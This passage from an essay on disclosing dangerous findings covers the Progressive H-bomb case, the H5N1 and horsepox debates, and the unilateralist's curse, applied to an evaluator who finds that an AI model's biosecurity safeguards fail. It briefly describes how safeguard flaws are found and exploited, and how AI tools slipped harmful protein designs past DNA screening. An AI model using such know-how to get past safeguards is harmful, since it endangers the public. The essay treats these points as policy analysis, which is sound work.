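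Unlike ordinary classified information, restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and stays so until officials release it. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". The law applies even to people who never agreed to secrecy, including a private citizen working alone from library books, whereas Szilard's moratorium had depended on persuading authors one by one. Wellerstein (2015), in *H-bomb headaches*, notes that no other kind of American defence information has this status.

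The evaluator's finding about a biological weapon is therefore not born secret, but a nuclear finding might be. Read literally, the definition covers an accurate account of a nuclear weapon that an AI model has pieced together from public documents. An evaluator who obtained such an account could not safely publish it, even if they had no security clearance and had signed no NDA.

The Commission seldom used its power against outsiders. When outsiders published guesses about weapons, its officials generally said "no comment", because telling an author that a guess was classified would have confirmed it. Sometimes officials appealed privately to an editor's patriotism. They occasionally revealed what was classified by declining to comment on one paragraph but commenting on the next.

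### Howard Morland's article

*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly that sold about 40,000 copies, commissioned the journalist Howard Morland in 1978 to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. That October, at Morland's request, Congressman Ronald Dellums sent questions about plutonium production to the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's role, and the department classified the questions.

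Morland then set out to explain the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. He had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never held a security clearance. Over six months he visited weapons plants and interviewed employees, with the department's permission and usually after saying what he was doing. He also read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the weapon.

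The Progressive hoped that demystifying the bomb would lead to more critical debate and help disarmament. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, also wanted to prove a point about "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". He reasoned that if a journalist with little scientific background could find the country's best-guarded secret, the secrecy was protecting nobody.

A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design. None had succeeded. He urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors dismissed the idea, he sent the draft to the government. In late February 1979 the editors also sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical details. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine refused, and on 8 March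 the government sued.

The government was asking for a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that, under its theory, the government had only to show that the article contained restricted data and that the magazine published it with the state of mind described in the Act. It did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or that officials had ever classified it.

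### Why Judge Warren stopped publication

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, began from American law's heavy presumption against prior restraint. The Supreme Court had left a narrow exception in 1931 for such things as the location of troops in wartime. Warren had to decide whether that exception could cover a magazine article in peacetime.

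Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement and that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But he thought a medium-sized country with enough industry and scientists might use it to avoid approaches that don't work. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American explosion, so he doubted that the information was as easy to find as the magazine claimed. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the weapon, swore that the article contained concepts absent from the public literature. Theodore Postol, a government laboratory employee, swore for the magazine that any competent physicist could derive them from Teller's encyclopedia article. Warren sided with Bethe and refused to appoint a panel of independent experts, saying it would only add more opinions.

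In 1971, the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the Progressive case was different because the Papers described past events, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no statute as specific as the Atomic Energy Act had applied.

The judge decided the matter on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would infringe a precious right, but later judges could correct him. Nobody could correct the mistake of wrongly allowing it, which might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

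The asymmetry is real, but Warren never estimated how much the article would raise the chance of a nuclear war. Without some estimate, the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost any detailed article about a sufficiently terrible weapon. He came closest in his findings of fact, where he wrote that publication could "materially reduce" the time some countries needed to build a hydrogen bomb, but he did not say whether he meant by months or decades.

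He had first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists, journalists and a lawyer, all with security clearances. The idea came from the Federation of American Scientists, which warned that genetic engineering might one day raise the same conflict. The parties did not agree, and on 26 March he issued the injunction.

### How the case collapsed

Much of the argument took place in secret. Morland and the editors refused clearances because getting them required signing agreements that would have prevented them from publishing. Their lawyers accepted clearances and so could not tell their clients what they had heard.

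On 25 April a group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn that officials had tacitly acknowledged in public filings that Morland's account was substantially correct. They cited sworn statements by the secretary of defence and a government expert, and said nobody could have deduced the account's accuracy from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but a Berkeley student newspaper printed it.

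Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found two weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. In June, Warren held that this error had not placed the reports in the public domain. He relied on an earlier ruling that readers treat a reporter's guess very differently from the word of an official in a position to know. By the same distinction, he found newspaper and magazine stories that touched on the secret too speculative to count as public disclosure.

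The case ended because of a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had not seen Morland's article. He set out his own deductions in 18 pages addressed to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. Wellerstein thinks officials were looking for a way out before they lost on appeal. The injunction had lasted six months, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether Warren had been right.

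Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that officials suspected laboratory scientists of leaking the government's secret filings after noticing similar wording in Hansen's letter. Hansen maintained that he had used public information. Government lawyers also admitted that some of the filings were "more sensitive" than the article. In trying to stop one journalist from publishing, the government had put more sensitive information in writing and shown it to more people.

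### Three arguments from the case

The government argued that information already in public could become dangerous once someone combined it. The argument is plausible. If the public literature leaves four questions about a technology open, with three plausible answers to each, a reader faces 81 combinations. An author who picks the right answer to each question reduces these to one, even though every answer was already public. In Morland's case, Warren similarly found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the type the United States used.

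The argument has no natural limit, because any fact can be part of some larger picture. An author accused of completing that picture cannot check the claim, because the government keeps the full picture secret. Officials who rely on the argument should have to state what the assembled facts would let someone do, and how long a competent group would take to be able to do it without the compilation. Tolman and Smyth supplied such a measure in 1945 with their 15-scientist test. AI models can now search and compare documents far faster than Morland could, so withholding a compilation probably delays others less than it did in 1979.

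The magazine replied that information found in open sources is not secret. Hansen's letter and Morland's lack of training support this. But Morland had interviewed weapons workers, which a foreign physicist with an encyclopedia could not do, and the government believed that someone with access to classified material had guided him. The failure of Rathjens's students also suggests that the work was hard. Morland showed that a determined outsider could find the answer, but publishing it could still have saved other people effort. He also could not be sure he was right until the government sued.

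Warren could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate policy, and he was surely right about the design of the weapon, since a voter can oppose the hydrogen bomb without knowing how it works. Knoll had a better argument for publishing the article, that only a real disclosure could prove the secrecy ineffective. But physicists with clearances could have confirmed privately that Morland had succeeded, if the government had let them say so.

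The magazine's general complaint about secrecy was stronger than its case for publishing this article. Dellums's questions about plutonium production concerned public spending and safety, and officials hid those too. Wilson recounts that after the Cold War the government disclosed that it had left about a fifth of its nuclear tests unannounced, and that researchers in the 1940s had conducted radiation experiments on patients without their informed consent. Citizens needed those facts, and publishing them would not have shown anyone how to build a weapon.

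### When the author is an insider

Morland had made no promises to anyone, so he is a poor model for an AI employee. Wellerstein offers a closer one from 1950, when *Scientific American* ran two articles on the hydrogen bomb a month apart. The Commission let the first pass, which was by Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work. It had several passages deleted from the second, by Bethe, including a basic point that Ridenour had already made. Ridenour was guessing, but a foreign reader could learn from Bethe's account what the government's laboratories had found.

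Officials have since tried to limit what former insiders publish. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes the case of Danny Stillman, a retired Los Alamos employee who wrote a book about his nine trips to Chinese nuclear sites. He had signed an NDA that required him to submit manuscripts for review, and officials at first told him he could publish none of the book. In 2015 the Department of Energy asked Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, to remove about a tenth of his memoir. Ford refused and published it. Wellerstein, who had helped Ford find public sources, saw nothing in the memoir that was still secret in practice and doubted that anyone would prosecute Ford.

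An AI employee who repeats a published rumour about the company's training methods is in Bethe's position. The rumour may be widely reported, but rivals learn from the employee which version to believe. In the example with 81 combinations, confirming one answer leaves 27. So "it was already public" is a weak defence for an insider, even where the NDA exempts public information, because the confirmation was not public.

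This kind of authority can also make a warning more credible. If the evaluator tells a regulator only that the model's safeguards fail, the regulator has reason to take this seriously because the evaluator was in a position to find out. A stranger would have to provide far more evidence to be believed.

The argument about harmless facts that add up also applies to AI insiders, even when the facts come from different people. Suppose one employee mentions that a flaw affects only long conversations, and another that engineers repaired it in the March update. Neither has revealed the method, but an attacker who still has access to the older version can now compare how the two versions handle long conversations until the difference appears. Insiders should therefore check what colleagues have already said before speaking publicly.

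## The bird flu papers of 2011–12: publishing a danger without its method

Smyth's rules of 1945 separated what the public could know about a weapon from what a bomb-maker could use. Biologists faced a similar task in 2011, after two groups made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first advised them to publish their findings but not their methods. It changed its advice in March 2012, partly because nobody had found a way to get the withheld details to the people who needed them.

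The H5N1 virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, though the true rate may be lower because mild cases go uncounted. It rarely infected people and hardly ever passed between them, but health officials feared that it would evolve to spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the hybrid killed none of the ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups.

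Fouchier had already told a flu conference that a "stupid" experiment had produced an airborne strain. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* also quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". So the world knew that such a virus was possible before any official had considered whether that information should be public.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Ehrlich writes in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns. The government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that included Ehrlich, a retired judge. The board could only advise, and journals did not always take such advice. In 2005 another journal published a study of a possible attack on the American milk supply even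 though the health department had asked it not to.

On 20 December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods or other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained their reasons in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Knowing that it could would help governments prepare for a pandemic, but the methods might help a person, organisation or government make the virus. The members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position with that of physicists in the 1940s.

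The journals and authors agreed, but *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* did so on the condition that the government provide a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to responsible scientists who needed them. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also paused this kind of experiment for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

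### Why the board reversed itself

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was not viable. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could use the list of mutations to check whether wild viruses were becoming more dangerous. Some participants also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, because neither research group had used new techniques. Critics said the organisers had invited so many flu virologists that the outcome was never in doubt, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

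The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains how the two sides interpreted the same evidence.

The majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. One author had explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The majority also expected the data to help surveillance, and feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information. This was a real risk, since countries had agreed a year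 earlier on rules for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of studying them, after Indonesia and others complained that they were giving more than they got.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling", because his virus seemed as harmful as its parent strain. They doubted that surveillance would benefit soon, because existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. They also thought that watching for the laboratory mutations might distract people from more important ones in nature. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) later conceded that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

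New facts were only part of the explanation. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said that officials had originally promised a way to share the details with selected people but now said it was impossible. In WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), he said this seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Another member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that no agency had been willing to take on the job.

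The vote is therefore weak evidence that withholding methods is a mistake. Some members may have preferred full publication to total silence, but a restricted version to both. Even the majority said the paper should not include any further information that would let someone build a virus both airborne and highly lethal.

### Nobody to hold the missing details

A US agency would have struggled to act as custodian of the details. The National Academies explain that the public can request any unclassified information a federal agency holds, unless a specific exemption applies. Classifying the details would have kept them from most of the foreign laboratories that were supposed to use them.

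Export law was another obstacle. Its rules on weapons-related technology normally exempt basic research, but only while scientists share it openly. When the two groups agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption, so their caution left them in a worse legal position than publishing would have. The organisers of the March meeting needed special licences from the American and Dutch governments before international experts could read the revised papers there, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies afterwards. At a meeting in London, Fouchier apologised for being unable to discuss his work in detail.

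Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the government accepted the board's new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. In November the board still described the choice as "binary", between open publication and severe restriction such as classification. A new federal policy allowed agencies to request voluntary redactions, but by June 2017 none had reported doing so.

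Secrecy also damaged the board's reputation. Ehrlich recalls that leaks, some inaccurate, and mistaken press reports made the board look bad, and that members could not correct the errors without breaking their promise of confidentiality. The board faced the credibility dilemma too, even though it had official standing and had seen all the evidence.

### Six levels of detail

The board divided the papers into conclusions and methods. An insider drafting a warning needs finer divisions, so the table splits the evaluator's warning about the AI model into six levels.

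| Level | What the evaluator could write | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "The model can help people make a biological weapon despite its safeguards." | Officials and the public know what to ask about. Attackers have a reason to search. |
| Size | "In 40 of 50 trials, it gave correct help with a step that stops most amateurs." | Officials can judge how urgent the problem is. Attackers learn that success would be worth the effort. |
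| Conditions | "The failure affects the version due out in three weeks, and an ordinary user could trigger it." | Officials know which product to hold back. Attackers know where to look. |
| Remedy | "The company should delay release until it has repaired the safeguards and an outside tester has checked them." | Officials know what to order. Attackers learn almost nothing. |
| Evidence | "An official can inspect the logs of all 50 trials, with the dangerous passages blacked out." | Sceptical officials can check the claim. Attackers gain only if the redaction is careless or the logs leak. |
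| Method | "The requests that defeat the safeguards are in the attached file, for your engineers only." | Engineers can reproduce and repair the flaw. An attacker could use it the same day. |

The danger does not rise evenly from one level to the next. A remedy is usually safer to publish than the exact conditions, but both can be vague or precise. A regulator who reads that "an ordinary user could trigger it" learns that restricting the model to paying customers would not solve the problem. Writing that "it happens only when the request is disguised as a school exercise" would give away most of the method. Advice to retest the safeguards reveals nothing, but advice to block a particular kind of request shows attackers what to try on every model that doesn't yet block it.

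Mathematicians can sometimes prove a result without revealing how they found it, but the evaluator's only evidence is the transcripts. Blacking out the dangerous passages leaves little more than scores and dates, so an official who wants more assurance has to trust a biologist who has read the originals.

The bird flu case was unusually difficult because surveillance laboratories in many countries needed part of the method, the list of dangerous mutations, to know what to look for. The evaluator's problem is easier because at first only the company's engineers need the method. If the same phrasing worked on other companies' models, many more engineers would need it, and the problem would be more like the bird flu case.

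The NSABB's November 2012 report also helps in deciding how long to withhold details. It listed four features that might justify restricting a paper on H5N1: the research could lead to substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures were missing or inadequate, and misuse would take little further information or skill. The evaluator's method has all four until the company repairs the model. The repair would be the missing countermeasure, so the evaluator could then publish more, provided nobody could still use the old version.

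### When the bare possibility is dangerous

The scheme assumes that telling people a danger exists does little harm. Bostrom's idea hazard is a reason to doubt this, because knowing that something can be done directs effort towards doing it. In a well-known example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made. Journalists later found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

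Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group will spend three months looking for a way past a model's safeguards only if it expects at least a 30 per cent chance of success. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a serious weakness exists, and a 50 per cent chance of finding it if so. The overall chance is 5 per cent, so the group does not try. If the evaluator then announces that the weakness exists, without revealing the method, the chance rises to 50 per cent and the group starts work.

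The usual reply is that people often suspect the danger already. If the group had thought a weakness 80 per cent likely, its chance of success would have been 40 per cent, and it would have started without any announcement. Users have bypassed the safeguards of so many AI models that a capable attacker would probably assume the next one has a weakness too. Health officials had also worried about an airborne H5N1 for years before Fouchier made one.

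The reply works less well for a surprising danger, or for one that experts suspect but cannot confirm. By the board's own account, the ferret experiments settled an open question, so publishing only the conclusions, as the board planned, would still have revealed to a weapons programme that the work could succeed. That knowledge alone would not have been enough to make a weapon, and Holtcamp notes that al-Qaeda is believed to have sought biological weapons in the early 2000s and failed. But an insider should consider what a capable attacker already believes before publishing even one sentence. If the danger would surprise such an attacker, the insider should tell officials well before telling the public.

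### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, a danger that few people had considered. Such bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognise them, and that they could then spread widely and cause deadly infections. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe, and published a technical report of about 300 pages on feasibility and risks.

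They could not say that everyone already suspected the danger. Their better argument for publishing was that the people most likely to create mirror bacteria were well-meaning researchers who did not know the risk. Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells themselves. A private warning would have missed laboratories they had never heard of, and research funders needed a public reason to refuse grants. A hostile reader could also do little with the idea for years, which gave the field time to change course.

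The case for releasing methods is also weaker for mirror bacteria than it was for bird flu. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, praises a 2013 rule that the government would fund work on a more transmissible H5N1 virus only if that virus could evolve naturally. Health officials have some use for knowing how such a virus could arise. Mirror bacteria would almost certainly never arise naturally, so instructions for making them would mainly help someone create the danger.

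### Tiered access to the protein designs

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, who had set up the kind of system that nobody could provide in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for customers trying to buy dangerous sequences. The researchers found that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software did not reliably flag the DNA that encodes them. The project's summary page, *The Paraphrase Project*, says they worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and repair the software.

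Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann discovered the problem in late 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop. They treated it much as security researchers treat a software flaw. Horvitz said in a Microsoft Research podcast that they first shared it quietly with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. They then spent ten months working confidentially with outside partners on testing and repair methods, and delayed publication until the repairs were in wide use.

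The tests used more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and even the repaired software missed a small fraction, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who had served on the NSABB in 2012, pointed out that checking might breach the treaties against biological weapons. The public therefore has good evidence that the screening had a gap, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous it was.

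The published paper describes the weakness and the repair. The sensitive data and software are with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how access works:

- Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
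- IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
- Approved researchers sign an agreement on how they will use the material, including a promise not to disclose it.
- IBBIS can release material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. This solves the problem Berns described, since a willing organisation now has the job and the money to do it. The arrangement also makes unusually good use of an NDA, which here covers material that is dangerous to spread rather than whatever a company would like to hide.

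The system had an easier task than the one planned in 2012, because the companies that most needed the data had helped to write the paper, while the bird flu details had to reach health laboratories around the world quickly. Outsiders also have to trust the committee not to refuse critics access. It is also unclear how much harm the restrictions prevent. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer that took part, told WBHM that his company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years.

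NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar idea to the tools themselves, so that the kind of access a user gets depends on the risk. A user might send requests through a supervised connection without receiving a copy of the tool. Similarly, a regulator could check the evaluator's claim by having a cleared expert try the phrasing on the company's system.

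The protein project took two years, so none of this would be quick enough for an evaluator who has three weeks and must start from nothing. The NSABB learned from its own late start that researchers and funders should consider the risks of publication before an experiment begins, not when a manuscript is ready. A contract for testing AI could likewise name, before the first trial, the official who will hear about a serious failure and the expert who may read the unredacted logs.

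## The horsepox synthesis: when any one of many people can publish

A contract can settle who hears about a failed AI test, but it binds only the people who sign it. When many people hold a secret, or could each discover it, the person most willing to publish decides for everyone. Joliot's decision to publish in 1939 did this to the physicists in New York who were holding back their neutron counts. Biologists faced the same problem after a Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, an extinct virus.

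In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his group at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not make people ill and probably no longer exists in nature. But Lentzos (2018) explains in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* that the work was also relevant to variola, the related virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people before a vaccination campaign wiped it out by 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus.

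Tonix, a drug company in New York, paid for the experiment. Seth Lederman, a drug company executive and co-author of the paper, was interested in horsepox as a possible basis for a safer smallpox vaccine, according to Michigan Public (2018). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had samples of horsepox but would not let the team use them commercially. Noyce and Evans (2018), who also co-wrote the paper, acknowledged in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that making the virus themselves gave them commercial freedom.

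Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release the following March, and the journal *Science* reported the story in July 2017. Yong reports in *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw in how science is done* that critics wrote to journals urging them not to publish the paper. Two leading journals rejected it, though not necessarily because of the danger. *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, after the publisher's committee on research open to misuse had found that the benefits outweighed the risks. The team's success was already public, so the committee was mainly deciding whether to release the method.

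### Lewis's hundred scientists

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the case was an instance of the *unilateralist's curse*, the tendency for a harmful act to be done too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone. In a passage that Lentzos quotes, Lewis imagines 100 scientists who each consider whether to synthesise horsepox. All of them act in good faith and would go ahead only if they thought the work good for humankind on balance. A single scientist who decides in favour will make the virus even if the other 99 decide against it.

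The same problem recurs with journals, because an author rejected by two cautious editors can try a third. American policy would not have helped. Lentzos points out that its list of agents requiring review did not include horsepox, and that it covered only research funded by the US government.

Noyce and Evans replied that they had not acted alone. They had informed the WHO, obtained their institution's approvals and a legal review, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They also argued that talented scientists do not need a blueprint, and that the work still takes advanced training, insider knowledge and uncommon facilities. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, agreed that the paper did not greatly change the likelihood of smallpox returning. Thiel had handled the paper as academic editor for *PLOS One*, so this was not an independent assessment.

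These defences are in some tension. If many scientists could do the work unaided, they learned little from the paper, but there were also many people who might do it unwisely. If few could, the unilateralist's curse was weaker, but everyone else had more to learn from the paper, whose methods Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, describes as highly detailed. Noyce and Evans can answer that nobody gains the practical skill from reading a paper, which is probably true today but will become less so as the tools improve.

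Lewis's argument shows that a decision left to the most optimistic person will go wrong more often than that person expects. It does not show that publication was a mistake, since a group of 100 scientists might also have voted for it. The argument also assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, but Tonix had a commercial interest, which could have produced the same result without the unilateralist's curse.

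### A model of honest mistakes

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the problem mathematically. Each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, such as disclosing a secret. Nobody knows the action's true value for the common good. Each person forms an estimate, equal to the true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Nobody is selfish, and the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

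Take a disclosure whose true value is −1, so that it would do more harm than good. Let each person's error follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. One person wrongly discloses only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. If *p* is that chance and *N* people make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them discloses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

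With five people the chance is 57.8%, and with twenty it is 96.8%, even though no individual is any more reckless. As a group grows, the average of its estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate moves further above it, and here the highest estimate determines the outcome. The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

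People can correct for this by disclosing only when their estimate of the net benefit is well above zero. To bring the chance that at least one of five people discloses back to 15.9%, each must disclose only if their estimate is above about 0.83. With twenty people the threshold rises to about 1.38. Bostrom and colleagues instead choose the threshold that gives the best results on average when good and bad disclosures are equally common. They get 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, so even a small team has reason to be much more careful than one person alone.

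The same assumptions make it possible to compare several ways for five people to decide.

| How the five decide | Chance that a harmful disclosure (−1) gets out | Chance that a useful disclosure (+1) gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above zero | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Each acts on an estimate above 0.83 | 15.9% | 98.5% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| The majority decides | 3.1% | 96.9% |
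| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Averaging does best overall because it uses everyone's information. The threshold of 0.83 stops far fewer harmful disclosures, but people can apply it without speaking to one another.

### Three remedies, and what they ask of an insider

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that people share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. The evaluator could ask the safety team whether anyone else has reproduced the result and whether engineers have fixed the flaw in a later version. The answers might keep the evaluator from raising a false alarm.

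Sharing has limits, though. People may not know who else holds the secret, the information may be too hazardous to pass around, and colleagues who know the same facts may still disagree. Inside a company, asking around also shows managers who is thinking of disclosing something outside the company, so an insider who fears retaliation may have to consult a lawyer or a regulator instead.

The second remedy, which an insider can apply without talking to anyone, is to imagine that everyone else with the same knowledge has decided against disclosure and ask whether disclosing still looks right. This is the case that matters, because one person's choice changes the outcome only when nobody else would disclose. Sensible bidders reason the same way when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

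An insider who makes this correction honestly will sometimes still disclose. In the example, an estimate of 3 is easily high enough to justify disclosure after the correction, but an estimate of 0.2 is not. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the full calculation, since the value of a real disclosure is seldom a single number. Insiders can still apply a rougher rule by requiring a clearer case for disclosure when more people know the information and could freely publish it.

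Insiders can also keep their own opinion but let a group decide what to do, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing law, hold a vote or let one member decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting, though nobody would accept it. American microbiologists acted as a group in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines the next February.

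For an AI insider, deferring means giving the evidence to a body that can decide and accepting its answer even if the insider dislikes it. This is a lot to ask when the body is the company's own board. A vote of the staff who know about the danger would be little better, because many of them own shares or built the system. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that existing institutions can be biased and that there is a case for giving everyone the action would affect a vote. The public cannot vote on a secret, but a regulator or an independent expert body can decide on its behalf.

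Without prompting, people seem to make only part of the correction. *It Only Takes One* (Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including AI researchers, doctors, judges and elected policymakers. Participants often acted when their own information only slightly favored acting, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which restrained them when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high. Staff who discover a grave danger in an unreleased model are in roughly that position, so fear of blame may already make them somewhat more cautious, as the correction requires.

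### Mavericks and people with something to hide

Bostrom and colleagues raise Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an objection to their own principle. Most of the people with access to the same documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a vote among a wider group might have supported him. They also accept that the curse may have done good on the whole, if other pressures had made people too timid.

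*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on that last concession. It argues that loyalty, lawsuits and lost promotions already deter people from breaking ranks, so a general rule of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. A commenter added that many of those who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they were not the impartial judges of the common good that the model assumes.

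Both points apply to AI companies. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date and the engineer who built the faulty safeguard are both poor members of the imaginary jury. An insider should give more weight to colleagues who have nothing to lose either way. The essay is less convincing about dangerous technology. It calls for caution with weapons but argues that well-meaning people cause little of the trouble there, because they understand the harm. Yet Evans and his colleagues published even though they fully understood the link with smallpox.

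Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, offers a better way to tell the cases apart, which is to ask whether a later check would catch one person's mistake. Societies often have institutions that do this. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because years of testing will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, where no later check can be relied on, and puts future AI in all three categories.

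Armstrong's test separates a confidential report to a regulator from a public post containing the method. The report resembles the chemist's molecule, since officials can check it, ask the company for its side and drop the matter if the insider was wrong. After a public post, there is no later stage at which someone else can catch the mistake. In the model, disclosure is all-or-nothing, but an insider can choose how much to disclose and to whom. The higher threshold should apply in full to publishing a method, and hardly at all to a careful report that names the danger to one official. Too many reports would waste officials' time, but officials can set poor ones aside.

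Even a private conversation can set off events that nobody can reverse. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb and at first decided to tell no one. When war came, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb. The paper credits him with triggering Britain's bomb project, but this overstates his role, since George Thomson had decided that spring to warn the government. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but like Szilard he could not take his warning back. Reporting information privately contains it better than posting it publicly only if the recipient has no strong reason to use it.

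### Shared mistakes and single vetoes

The 57.8% figure is correct only if the five people make independent errors. Colleagues at one company usually read the same test report and hear the same briefing, so they tend to make the same errors. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a source that all five share, the chance of a harmful disclosure falls to about 41%. If they share the whole error, the chance is 15.9%, the same as for one person.

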